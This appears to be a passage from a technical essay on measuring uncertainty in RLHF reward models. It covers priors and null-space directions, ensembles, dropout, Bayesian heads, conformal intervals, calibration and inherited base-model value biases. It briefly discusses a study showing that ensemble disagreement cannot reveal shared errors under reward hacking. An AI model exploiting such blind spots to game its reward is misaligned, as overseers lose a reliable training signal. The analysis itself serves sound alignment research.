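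Suppose a developer knows only that the courtesy weight is between −3 and 3. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 0.5 gives a 95% interval of −1.39 to 1.39, and the forty comparisons leave it unchanged. This interval excludes most of the range the developer considers possible. A uniform prior over the whole range, though seemingly more neutral, assigns a probability of one-third to weights beyond 2 in size, at which the more courteous of two otherwise identical responses wins either more than 88% or less than 12% of the time. The developer has no evidence for that probability either. Backus's objection to replacing a limit with a distribution applies fully here, because more data of the same kind will not correct the choice of prior.

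Bayesians and frequentists also mean different things by 95%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a set of notes adapted partly from Stark's work, traces the difference to whether a hypothesis can have a probability of being true. To a frequentist, the claim that the courtesy weight exceeds 1 is either true or false. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. The Gaussian interval for courtesy does not have this property, since it contains the true weight in every repetition if that weight is 1 and in none if it is 2. Its coverage is 95% only when averaged over true weights drawn from the prior.

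Bayesians reply that every method that produces an estimate makes an assumption, stated or not. In reward learning, for example, Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, although Ng and Russell did not present it that way. Jackiewicz makes a similar point about non-Bayesian methods in solar physics, where the analyst's tuning choices "can be somewhat subjective and non-rigorous". An explicit prior at least lets readers change the assumption and see what happens to the answer.

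Physicists already make this check. In *Empirical-Bayes Unfolding of γ-ray Spectra*, Mjøs, Lima and colleagues (2026) use a detector's blurred spectrum to infer the gamma rays that a nucleus emitted. They examine contraction from prior to posterior, test how their results depend on the way they construct the prior, and compare the results with those of a frequentist method. Their main result is the spectrum at the detector's resolution, because the fine detail of the unblurred spectrum is only weakly constrained. The counterpart for a reward model would be to report the contrasts that the comparisons resolve instead of the individual weights.

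For the linear reward model, increasing the prior variance by 1% increases the posterior variance along an eigenvector of F by about 1% times λ/(f + λ), which is 1 minus the resolution. With the forty original comparisons, reducing λ from 2 to 0.5 quadruples the prior variance. The posterior variance along (1, 1, 0) rises by only 7%, from 0.045 to 0.049, while the posterior variance for courtesy rises from 0.5 to 2.

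A sensitivity check must vary the prior's mean as well as its width. If the prior mean θ0 is zero, the estimated courtesy weight is zero for every λ, which could look like a robust finding that labelers are indifferent to courtesy.

Even when λ is learned from the comparisons, the probability of the observed choices depends on λ only through the directions that affect those choices. If the true weights on correctness and length are small, the method will choose a large λ and apply it to courtesy too. The courtesy weight then gets a narrow posterior because the other weights were small. This is reasonable if all the weights are similar in size, but the comparisons cannot show whether the courtesy weight is similar to the others.

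## How machine learning reports reward uncertainty

Public evaluations of reward models usually report accuracy without the posterior. Accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the model scores the best response highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,865 prompts in six categories, including mathematics, safety and factuality. In five categories, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random scores would be right 25% of the time. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its six category scores. The best of more than 100 models scored 84.1 out of 100.

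The sixth category contains 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these questions, Malik and colleagues also check whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. They use the sizes of the scores but still treat each score as exact.

Newer papers do the same. *Skill-RM* (2026) compares reward models by giving one percentage for each of three benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) does so for five benchmarks that test whether a model prefers the better response. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes accuracy on fixed datasets as the established approach and cites research that casts doubt on whether this accuracy predicts how a reward model will perform on new inputs or in training.

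An accuracy figure can have an error bar, which shows how precisely the benchmark measures accuracy. The best model on RewardBench 2 got 66.3% on the 160 prompts about following precise instructions, with a standard error of about 4 points. More test prompts would reduce that error without making the reward any better determined.

### Adding an uncertainty to the score

A standard reward model outputs one number with no measure of its reliability, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). Researchers therefore have to add one. *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, puts the most common methods in the same form. Each method assigns a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval for the reward is r ± m·u, where the developer chooses the multiplier m.

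An ensemble consists of K reward models, or K heads on one network. The reward is the average of their scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

u = √( Σ (r_i − r)² / (K − 1) ).

One ensemble in RewardUQ has 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model. Another has eight LoRA adapters, each of which modifies the whole network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a design that takes less compute. Developers partly train a two-billion-parameter model with one linear head, attach nine more heads, then freeze the network and continue training only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 weights in total.

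Variance estimates from small ensembles are imprecise. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for an ensemble of K members, which is 71% for five members, 53% for eight and 32% for 20.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single model. The model scores the same response repeatedly, each time with a fraction p of its internal values, chosen at random, set to zero, and u is the standard deviation of the scores. RewardUQ applies this method to a language model trained by direct preference optimization, with 20 scorings per response and p between 1% and 10%.

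For a linear head, we can work out what dropout measures. If the software divides the surviving features by 1 − p to keep the average reward unchanged, the variance of the reward is

p/(1 − p) · Σ θ_j² z_j²,

where the sum runs over the features. The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula. With p = 0.1, dropout gives the courtesy weight, still at its prior mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.27. If the prior mean were zero, dropout would give zero, as if the comparisons had shown that labelers were indifferent to courtesy. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71 in both cases. RewardUQ applies dropout before the layer that predicts words, where the relation is more complicated, so the formula is only a guide to that method.

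The Bayesian linear head uses the Gaussian approximation to the posterior, known as the Laplace approximation. Its covariance is (F + λI)⁻¹, so

u = √( zᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹z ).

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) explain in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* why researchers usually restrict the calculation to the last layer. The curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so their head, with about 512 weights, needs some 262,000 entries, while their whole language model, with 70 million weights, would need about 5 quadrillion. They use the result to choose new comparisons, in part by finding a rival response whose chance of beating the current best is most uncertain. This rule can select a comparison between a courteous and a curt answer, because the posterior stays wide in the null space.

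### Label noise and prediction intervals

Fang and colleagues use a second linear head to learn a variance that represents disagreement among labelers. More comparisons can make the estimate of this variance more precise, but they cannot reduce the disagreement itself.

RewardUQ gives a formula that separates label noise from epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If p_θ is the probability of a particular choice under the weights θ, the variance of the choice (coded as 0 or 1) is

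Var(p_θ) + average of p_θ(1 − p_θ),

where both terms are taken over the posterior. The first term is epistemic and the second is label noise. Suppose every plausible set of weights gives a probability of 50%. The terms are then 0 and 0.25. If half of the plausible weights give 0% and the other half give 100%, the terms are 0.25 and 0. The average prediction is 50% either way, but only in the second case would more comparisons help.

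The variance head has its own prior. If no response in the dataset is in French, plain gradient descent never changes the head's weight on French. If that weight starts at zero, a French response gets the same predicted variance as an otherwise identical English one, even though the comparisons contain no information about French.

Other methods predict a range of rewards. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a model to predict quantiles, the values below which given fractions of rewards fall. For the quantile at level τ, training minimizes the pinball loss,

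τ · max(0, e) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −e),

where e is the observed reward minus the prediction. For τ = 0.9, a prediction that is one unit too low costs 0.9 and one that is one unit too high costs 0.1. The best prediction is therefore high enough that about 90% of rewards fall below it.

Pan and colleagues then adjust the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses a held-out calibration set. The predicted quantiles divide the possible rewards for each response into slices of equal probability, and each interval is the narrowest block of a given number of adjacent slices. For each calibration response, the method finds how many slices the interval needs to include the observed reward. With 999 calibration responses and a target coverage of 90%, it takes the 900th-smallest of these numbers and uses that many slices for every new response.

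The new intervals contain the observed reward at least 90% of the time if the new responses and the calibration responses are exchangeable, as they are when both come independently from the same source. Training a language model breaks this condition because it changes the model's responses. Pan and colleagues point out that a language model in training produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

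The 90% coverage is also an average over all responses. If 1% of responses are courteous, the intervals could miss the reward of every courteous response and still reach the target by covering 91% of the others. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it assumes that the learned quantiles approach the true ones. The method also needs a numerical reward for each calibration response, which a comparison does not provide.

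### A comparison of four methods

RewardUQ tests the ensemble of small heads, the LoRA ensemble, dropout and the Bayesian head. The training sets are UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000). The starting models are general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models, built from Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The LoRA and dropout methods take more compute to train, so their tests stop at 4 billion parameters. The final test is RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

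RewardUQ calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and C_T and C_F are the numbers of confident ones among them, the ranking score is

C_T/(T + αF) − C_F/(F + αT), with α = 0.2.

A developer can sometimes improve a model's ranking score by discarding useful information about uncertainty. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of its correct predictions and 4 of its incorrect ones. Its ranking score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. If the developer shrinks every interval to zero width, the model becomes confident about everything and the score rises to 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40.

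Two calibration scores partly guard against this. One is the calibration error defined earlier, with predictions grouped into bins. The other, the expected bound calibration error, measures only how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. Bounds of 0% and 100% on every prediction would give a perfect score of zero, so this score detects only bounds that are too narrow. When tuning each method on UltraFeedback, RewardUQ excludes settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then picks the remaining setting with the highest ranking score.

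The multiplier m also differs between methods. RewardUQ uses 2 for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. For a Gaussian, these choices give intervals that contain 95% and 38% of the probability, so their widths are not comparable.

More basically, separate intervals ignore correlated errors, so a reward gap can look much less certain than it is. In the three-feature example with the forty original comparisons, λ = 2 and a prior mean of zero, suppose both answers are courteous but only one is correct and long. If the labelers value only correctness, the expected rewards are 0.91 and 0. Their standard deviations are 0.77 and 0.71, mostly because the courtesy weight is unknown. With m = 1 the intervals overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident. But the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.30, because courtesy affects both rewards equally and cancels.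 RewardUQ adds the two half-widths to bound the gap, which gives a half-width of 1.48 and a 36% to 92% range for the probability that the correct answer wins. Using the gap's posterior standard deviation instead gives 65% to 77%.

The Bayesian head gets the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads does better when both train on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size matter more than the method. The two methods that freeze the network do much better starting from Skywork than from Qwen3, and with Qwen3 they do worse than the two that train the network. Improvements shrink as models get larger, which RewardUQ attributes to overconfidence.

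Calibration differs much less. Calibration error is typically below 0.10 for predictions and below 0.04 for bounds, though the bound error rises sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the largest Qwen3 model.

The result about starting models shows how much the prior matters. A Skywork model has already learned from 26 million pairs, but the F of a new Bayesian head includes only the new comparisons, so everything learned from the earlier pairs counts as prior. This prior improves the predictions, but u does not show how much of a reward came from it.

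### What ensemble spread measures

RewardUQ trains its ensembles with the two penalties mentioned earlier. With γ for the strength of the second and d for the number of weights, the loss for each member is

average cross-entropy loss + (λ/d)‖θ − θ_start‖² + γ · average of (r(preferred) + r(rejected))².

The first penalty keeps the members different by holding each one near its own random start. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second penalty to deal with the free constant for each prompt. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, while another gives them 11 and 10. The members agree on the gap, but their scores for the first response have a standard deviation of about 7. The penalty pushes both members' rewards towards 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the spurious spread.

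The second penalty can also reduce spread that reflects real ignorance. Suppose that both answers are courteous in 20 of the 40 original pairs and curt in the other 20. The courtesy weight cancels from every gap but not from the sum of the two rewards, so the penalty pulls it towards zero. For linear heads with λ = 2, γ = 0.01 and random starts with a variance of 0.5, the variance of the courtesy weight across members falls from 0.50 to 0.16, even though the labels contain no information about courtesy.

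Without the second penalty, the resolution matrix gives a simple formula for the spread. Suppose all members have linear heads and fit the same comparisons, each with the squared penalty from the earlier derivation, and let member i start from the weights θ_i. Replacing the prior mean θ0 by θ_i in the formula for the fitted weights gives

θ̂_i = Rθ_true + (F + λI)⁻¹s + (I − R)θ_i.

The first two terms are the same for every member, apart from small differences in w, so the members differ only through (I − R)θ_i. If all members have the same starting weights, they agree in every direction, including directions where the data contain no information. For example, if every member started with a courtesy weight of 0.8, they would all score the courteous answer higher.

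If the starting weights are independent draws from the prior, their covariance is I/λ and the covariance of the fitted weights is

(I − R)²/λ,

whereas the exact posterior covariance is (I − R)/λ. The extra factor of I − R makes the spread too small wherever the data are informative. The table below shows variances for all forty-four comparisons with λ = 2, in directions of length 1.

| Direction | Exact posterior | Random starts, same labels | Same start, new labels |
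|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.041 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Courtesy, (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column is the square of the scatter from the earlier comparison of resolution and variance. Adding it to the third column gives the exact posterior variance, so an ensemble needs both random starts and variation in the labels to match the posterior. New labels are expensive, but each member can instead train on a different random resample of the original comparisons, a method called the bootstrap. With enough comparisons, and if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the bootstrap produces about the same variance as new labels. Some of the reward ensembles that RewardUQ reviews use it, while others vary only the random seed.

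Random starts can also be used to measure resolution if the developer records the spread before training. Along an eigenvector of F, training on the same labels multiplies the standard deviation by 1 − f/(f + λ), or 1 minus the resolution. The standard deviation of the courtesy weight stays the same, so the resolution of that weight is zero. Along (1, −1, 0) the standard deviation halves, so the resolution is 0.5. The spread after training is not enough to determine the resolution, because a small value can mean that the data were informative or that the starts were close together.

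The networks' starting weights can be very close together. One of RewardUQ's small networks has 1,024 input features and two hidden layers of 128 units, and is trained on 62,000 comparisons with λ = 0.1. After rescaling to a summed loss, the penalty corresponds to a prior variance of about 12 for each weight, but the random starting weights in the first layer have a variance of about 0.002. For two of the ten starting models, tuning removed the penalty. Where the comparisons are uninformative, the spread of such an ensemble mainly reflects how the software initializes the weights.

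If all the members of a reward ensemble had the same starting weights, even the strictest setting of Menke's variance threshold would keep the courtesy weight, because it would be identical in every member.

### Errors that ensemble members share

Subtracting the true weights from the formula above gives the error of each member:

(I − R)(θ_i − θ_true) + (F + λI)⁻¹s.

If the starts vary around a common value θ0, averaging many members removes the variation, but the average still has the error (I − R)(θ0 − θ_true). The spread does not depend on this error. Suppose the starts for courtesy have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but the labelers dislike courtesy and its true weight is −1. The members then agree to within about 0.1, while their average is wrong by 1.8.

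Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that real reward models have both problems: disagreement that the usual tests miss, and errors that all ensemble members share. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On a summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they chose differently more than half the time.

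Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed with each other more, and ensembles of them helped less. The reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, and a still larger reward model compared their picks with the original language model's summaries. The picks of a single large model won 85.3% of the time, those of an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those of an ensemble with separate pretraining won 90%. We would expect this order from the linear formula, since members with different starting points share less error.

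The reward models in the ensemble still shared errors even when they were pretrained separately. In a dataset of helpful dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. The experiment does not show whether the reward models acquired these preferences from similar pretraining or from features that correlate with lists and length in the comparisons, either of which would affect every member of the ensemble.

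*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a 2026 study of models that predict a robot's movements, examined an ensemble whose members had 89% of their parameters in common. It concludes that the spread of such members cannot express uncertainty that the shared network does not represent. The same holds for reward heads on a frozen language model, because none of them can distinguish responses with the same z.

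The strongest recent result is in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which proves that disagreement among ensemble members cannot be used to detect an error they all share. The paper treats each score as the true quality plus an error. If every member overrates lists by 0.5, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were better by 0.5 and the members made no such error. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases, so finding the error requires outside evidence of quality.

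Afrin and Shihab also measure how much independent information an ensemble contains. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. For four reward models, they estimate this number at about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The estimate may be too low because they measure errors against another reward model, and any independent noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four. Averaging still helped in a separate test on mathematics problems, where ensembles of five picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single models did.

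Adding members to an ensemble does not remove a bias that they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, the language model trained on its average reward approaches the best policy for that average. The average still contains the shared bias, so the policy inherits it.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which appears as disagreement between ensemble members, and an invisible part, which includes their shared errors. As models grow, the visible part shrinks more slowly than the invisible part, so disagreement captures a larger share of the total. However, the study concerns text prediction rather than reward modeling. Members of a reward ensemble often share a pretrained network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that larger reward models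 with shared pretraining continued to overrate each other's choices.

Shared errors may also explain why disagreement has been a poor guide to collecting data. According to Afrin and Shihab, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that this was because the ensemble members shared a pretrained model. In the linear case, members with the same starting point never disagree about courtesy, so this method would never select the comparisons that the dataset lacks.

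### Why calibration misses the null space

Developers can check predicted probabilities against held-out comparisons, which usually come from the same source as the training data. If the two answers in every training pair are equally courteous, the two answers in every held-out pair normally are too. The courtesy weight then cancels out of every test prediction.

Suppose the true weights for correctness, length and courtesy are (1, 0, −1), and the model fitted to the forty original comparisons has weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.8). On held-out pairs of the same kind, it predicts that the correct answer will win 71% of the time, and the true rate is 73%. With enough pairs, the calibration error is about 0.02, which looks excellent. Changing the courtesy weight to 5 or −5 would leave the accuracy and the calibration error unchanged.

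On new kinds of pairs, the same model does badly.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first wins | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long, incorrect and short | 71% | 73% |
| Correct and short, incorrect and long | 50% | 73% |
| Courteous, curt | 69% | 27% |

A few informative pairs in the test set may not be enough to reveal the problem. If 1% of the held-out pairs differed only in courtesy and the rest were of the first kind, the overall calibration error would rise from about 0.018 to at most 0.022. A validation set of 1,000 pairs, like the one RewardUQ uses for tuning, would contain only ten such pairs, and random variation could easily hide the increase.

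A test set from another source can do better because its pairs may vary in ways that the training pairs do not. RewardUQ, for example, trains on three datasets and tests on RewardBench. If the courtesy weight is wrong, a test set with enough comparisons between courteous and curt answers will show it. But if the true courtesy weight happens to be 0.8, the model's predictions about courtesy will be perfectly calibrated even though it learned nothing about courtesy from its training data. Calibration measures whether a prediction is right regardless of its origin, so resolution is needed to measure how much of the prediction came from the training comparisons.

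The final table lists what each quantity estimates. Only posterior contraction, which *The Alignment Auditor* reports as a single total, is defined as a comparison of the posterior with the prior.

| Reported quantity | What it estimates | Does it separate data from prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model ranks test responses correctly | No |
| Calibration error | How closely predicted probabilities match choices on the test pairs | No |
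| Ranking score | A mixture of accuracy and confidence | No |
| Ensemble spread, same start and labels | Randomness in training; zero in the linear case | No |
| Ensemble spread, same start, resampled comparisons | Sensitivity to the labels; zero in the null space | No |
| Ensemble spread, random starts, same labels | Variation in the starts that survives training | Only when compared with the spread before training |
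| Dropout spread | Sensitivity to missing features | No |
| Variance from a Bayesian head | Posterior variance | Only when compared with the prior variance |
| Predicted variance | Disagreement among labelers | No |
| Conformal interval | Range of rewards for responses like those in the calibration set | No |
| Posterior contraction | Reduction in variance from prior to posterior | Yes, if reported for each direction with correlations included |

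## What the pretrained model contributes to a reward

In the three-feature example, the courtesy weight of 0.8 came from outside the comparisons. A language-model reward model has a far larger outside source, the base model whose weights it starts from. That base model was trained on many orders of magnitude more text than any preference dataset contains.

The base model affects the reward in two ways. It supplies the features z, so it determines which responses the reward model can tell apart. It also supplies an initial bias, because it gives some answers a higher probability than others before any labeler has made a choice. Developers accept this influence because scoring a response requires some grasp of its meaning. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives this as the reason they usually build reward models by fine-tuning a language model.

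The direct way to measure the pretrained model's contribution is a base swap. A developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, each starting from a different pretrained model, and checks which judgments change.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each for one pass on the same preference dataset, tuning only the learning rate separately, and tested the results on RewardBench. Among models of similar size, the best base beat the popular Llama 3 models by 3% to 14%. These results show that the base matters for accuracy, but not how it affects rewards on questions that have no right answer.

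### Love or freedom

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the models' vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Two of the models came from one developer, who used the same preference data for both. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first.

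The follow-up *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was more than an anecdote, using a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The analysis used ranks because raw scores from different reward models have different scales and starting points.

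When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect is medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), meaning the two families' averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference also appears in the ten highest-scoring answers from the whole shared vocabulary. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

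When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This rules out the explanation that Llama-based models give agency words high scores whatever the question. A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave a less clear result. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, but for both the best and the worst thing. That difference may reflect which words a model favours as answers more than what it rates as good.

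The ten models differ in more than their base. Six use Llama and four use Gemma, but three of the Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion. Their developers and training data differ too. To attribute the split to the base, we need to find it in the base models and then reproduce it in a controlled experiment.

### The same split in the base models

Christian and colleagues ranked agency and communion nouns by the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to them as answers to the same prompts. They found the split again in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. No reward model was involved, so reward training can't have created the split.

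They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)),

where π₁ is the reference model, π₂ is the trained one, and c(x) is the free constant for each prompt. The formula works for almost any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. It then gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. Suppose that Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama does so 40% of the time. The implicit reward for "Freedom" is then β log 4, or 1.4β.

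The formula overrates very improbable tokens. If a meaningless token has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁹ under Llama, its implicit reward is 6.9β, far above that of "Freedom", even though both models would almost never produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With β = 1, the score for "Freedom" becomes 0.35 and the score for the meaningless token falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. To test the weighted score, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the score recovered those words.

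On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" is the token that most distinguishes Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, and "Love" is at the opposite end of the ranking, next to a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a single language model's next-token scores define a reward, provided that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations. Most text on the internet does not meet this condition, so a reward derived this way would measure what people tend to write and only partly what they value. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that using a model's log-probabilities as a reward favours trivial text.

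Ordinary reward models may have a mild form of the same problem. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that seven to ten of the ten models, depending on the prompt, scored common words higher than rare ones. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in two to eight models. They suggest that the effect of word frequency comes from the base model.

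### Training on the same comparisons from different bases

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings: two passes through the data, LoRA updates of rank 32, and the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained on either the Skywork dataset or subsets of the larger Unified Feedback collection. In an exploratory extension, they added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. For comparison, they included two reward models that other researchers had trained on a much larger mixture of data.

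| Bases | Preference pairs | Gap between agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrows early, then stays open |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Smaller with more pairs; mitigating it takes about 100,000 or more |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | Up to 106,000 | Stays open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained separately | More than 630,000 | Still large |

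In the Skywork run, the gap was widest at the first snapshot. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 comparisons and before the end of the first pass. The first snapshot came after 16,000 comparisons (1,000 steps of 16 pairs each), so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap was at the start.

The largest number in the table is the weakest evidence because the developers of those two models kept the base model's word-prediction layer and added a regularizer that preserves the network's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues point out that this may also preserve the base model's biases. In the terms used here, the regularizer raises λ, so the gap after 630,000 pairs doesn't show how large a gap ordinary training on that much data would leave.

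LoRA also restricts how far a network can move from its starting point, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the gap. The effect of data quantity is hard to separate from that of training length, because every run made two passes over its data. With 13,000 pairs, that gives about 1,600 training steps, and with 106,000 it gives about 13,000. Extra steps alone would probably not have closed the gap, since most of the steps in the Skywork run came after the gap had stopped narrowing.

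Christian and colleagues add that they tested only a few base models and two kinds of value in these runs, and that one-word answers limit the questions they can ask. Their 2025 study had found similar patterns in optimized answers of several tokens, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, preference datasets consist mostly of full-length responses, and few labelers have chosen between "love" and "freedom" as complete answers, so the comparisons probably contain little direct information about the contrast being tested. The base model should matter less for the kinds of response that labelers compared often.

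### Related experiments on language models

Two other studies varied the base model and the fine-tuning data separately, but they tested language models, not reward models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two algorithms, for eight combinations in total. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

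The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset moved the weights in the expected direction, but the Qwen and Llama models did not converge on the same weights. In general, Qwen models continued to put more weight on being informative, and Llama models put more on appearances. This persistence is partly due to preference training itself, which normally penalizes a language model for moving away from its starting point. Every run with a separate reward model also used the same one, which had already been trained on parts of both datasets, so those runs provide little evidence about how comparisons shape a reward.

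Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to choose higher numbers after seeing a high number in the question. Pretraining had the larger influence, since models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. But the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03.

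### The gap in terms of (I − R)θ0

The linear formula explains why a base swap isolates the prior. Two reward models with the same features, comparisons and λ but different prior means, θ0_A and θ0_B, differ in the same way as ensemble members with different starting weights:

θ̂_A − θ̂_B = (I − R)(θ0_A − θ0_B).

Along an eigenvector of F, the share of an initial disagreement that survives training is therefore 1 minus the resolution.

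The formula also predicts how a gap shrinks as comparisons are added. If new comparisons resemble the old ones, the data information f grows in proportion to the number of pairs n. The share of the gap that remains, λ/(f + λ), is then 1/(1 + n/n₀), where n₀ is the number of pairs at which f = λ. If n₀ were 13,000, half of the initial gap would remain after 13,000 pairs and 11% after 106,000.

This broadly matches the Llama and Gemma runs, but not the Qwen result. If the contrast between agency and communion were an eigenvector of F, the same share of the gap would remain for every pair of base models. But comparisons that narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma left the gap with Qwen open.

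This is probably because a new base changes the features as well as θ0. The vectors u change, and F and R change with them. Different features alone can produce a disagreement, even when both prior means are zero. For example, a rater who values only correctness judges the forty original comparisons, in which the correct answer is always longer. Base A represents length as before, so each pair differs by (1, 1). Base B represents length twice as strongly, so each pair differs by (1, 2). With λ = 2, the fitted weights are (0.45, 0.45) for A and (0.19, 0.38) for B.

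Model A gives a short correct answer and a long incorrect one equal rewards. Model B scores the incorrect answer 0.58 higher, which gives the correct one a 36% chance of winning. Both models were fitted to the same labels with θ0 = 0, so (I − R)θ0 contributed nothing to either reward. They disagree because B's features make it easier to fit the choices using length.

The formula is also inexact because a standard reward model starts with a new scoring head, so the base model's preference for "Freedom" is not that head's θ0. The preference has to reach the reward through the features and weights of the network below the head, and Christian and colleagues say that further research is needed to work out how. A base swap measures everything the base contributes, including but not limited to (I − R)θ0.

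### What disagreement and agreement between bases show

If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well but disagree about a new pair of responses, something other than the comparisons must account for the disagreement. Because this argument doesn't depend on the linear formula, a base swap is useful for large networks.

This inference depends on the reward models fitting the data equally well. If a base model cannot represent a distinction that the labelers made, its reward model may misrank a pair even though the data determine the correct ranking. Random variation can also produce disagreement, so a careful test would involve training each base with several seeds and checking whether results differ more between bases than between seeds. Christian and colleagues fixed the seeds in their controlled runs, but the same split appeared in ten independent reward models, so chance is an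 unlikely explanation.

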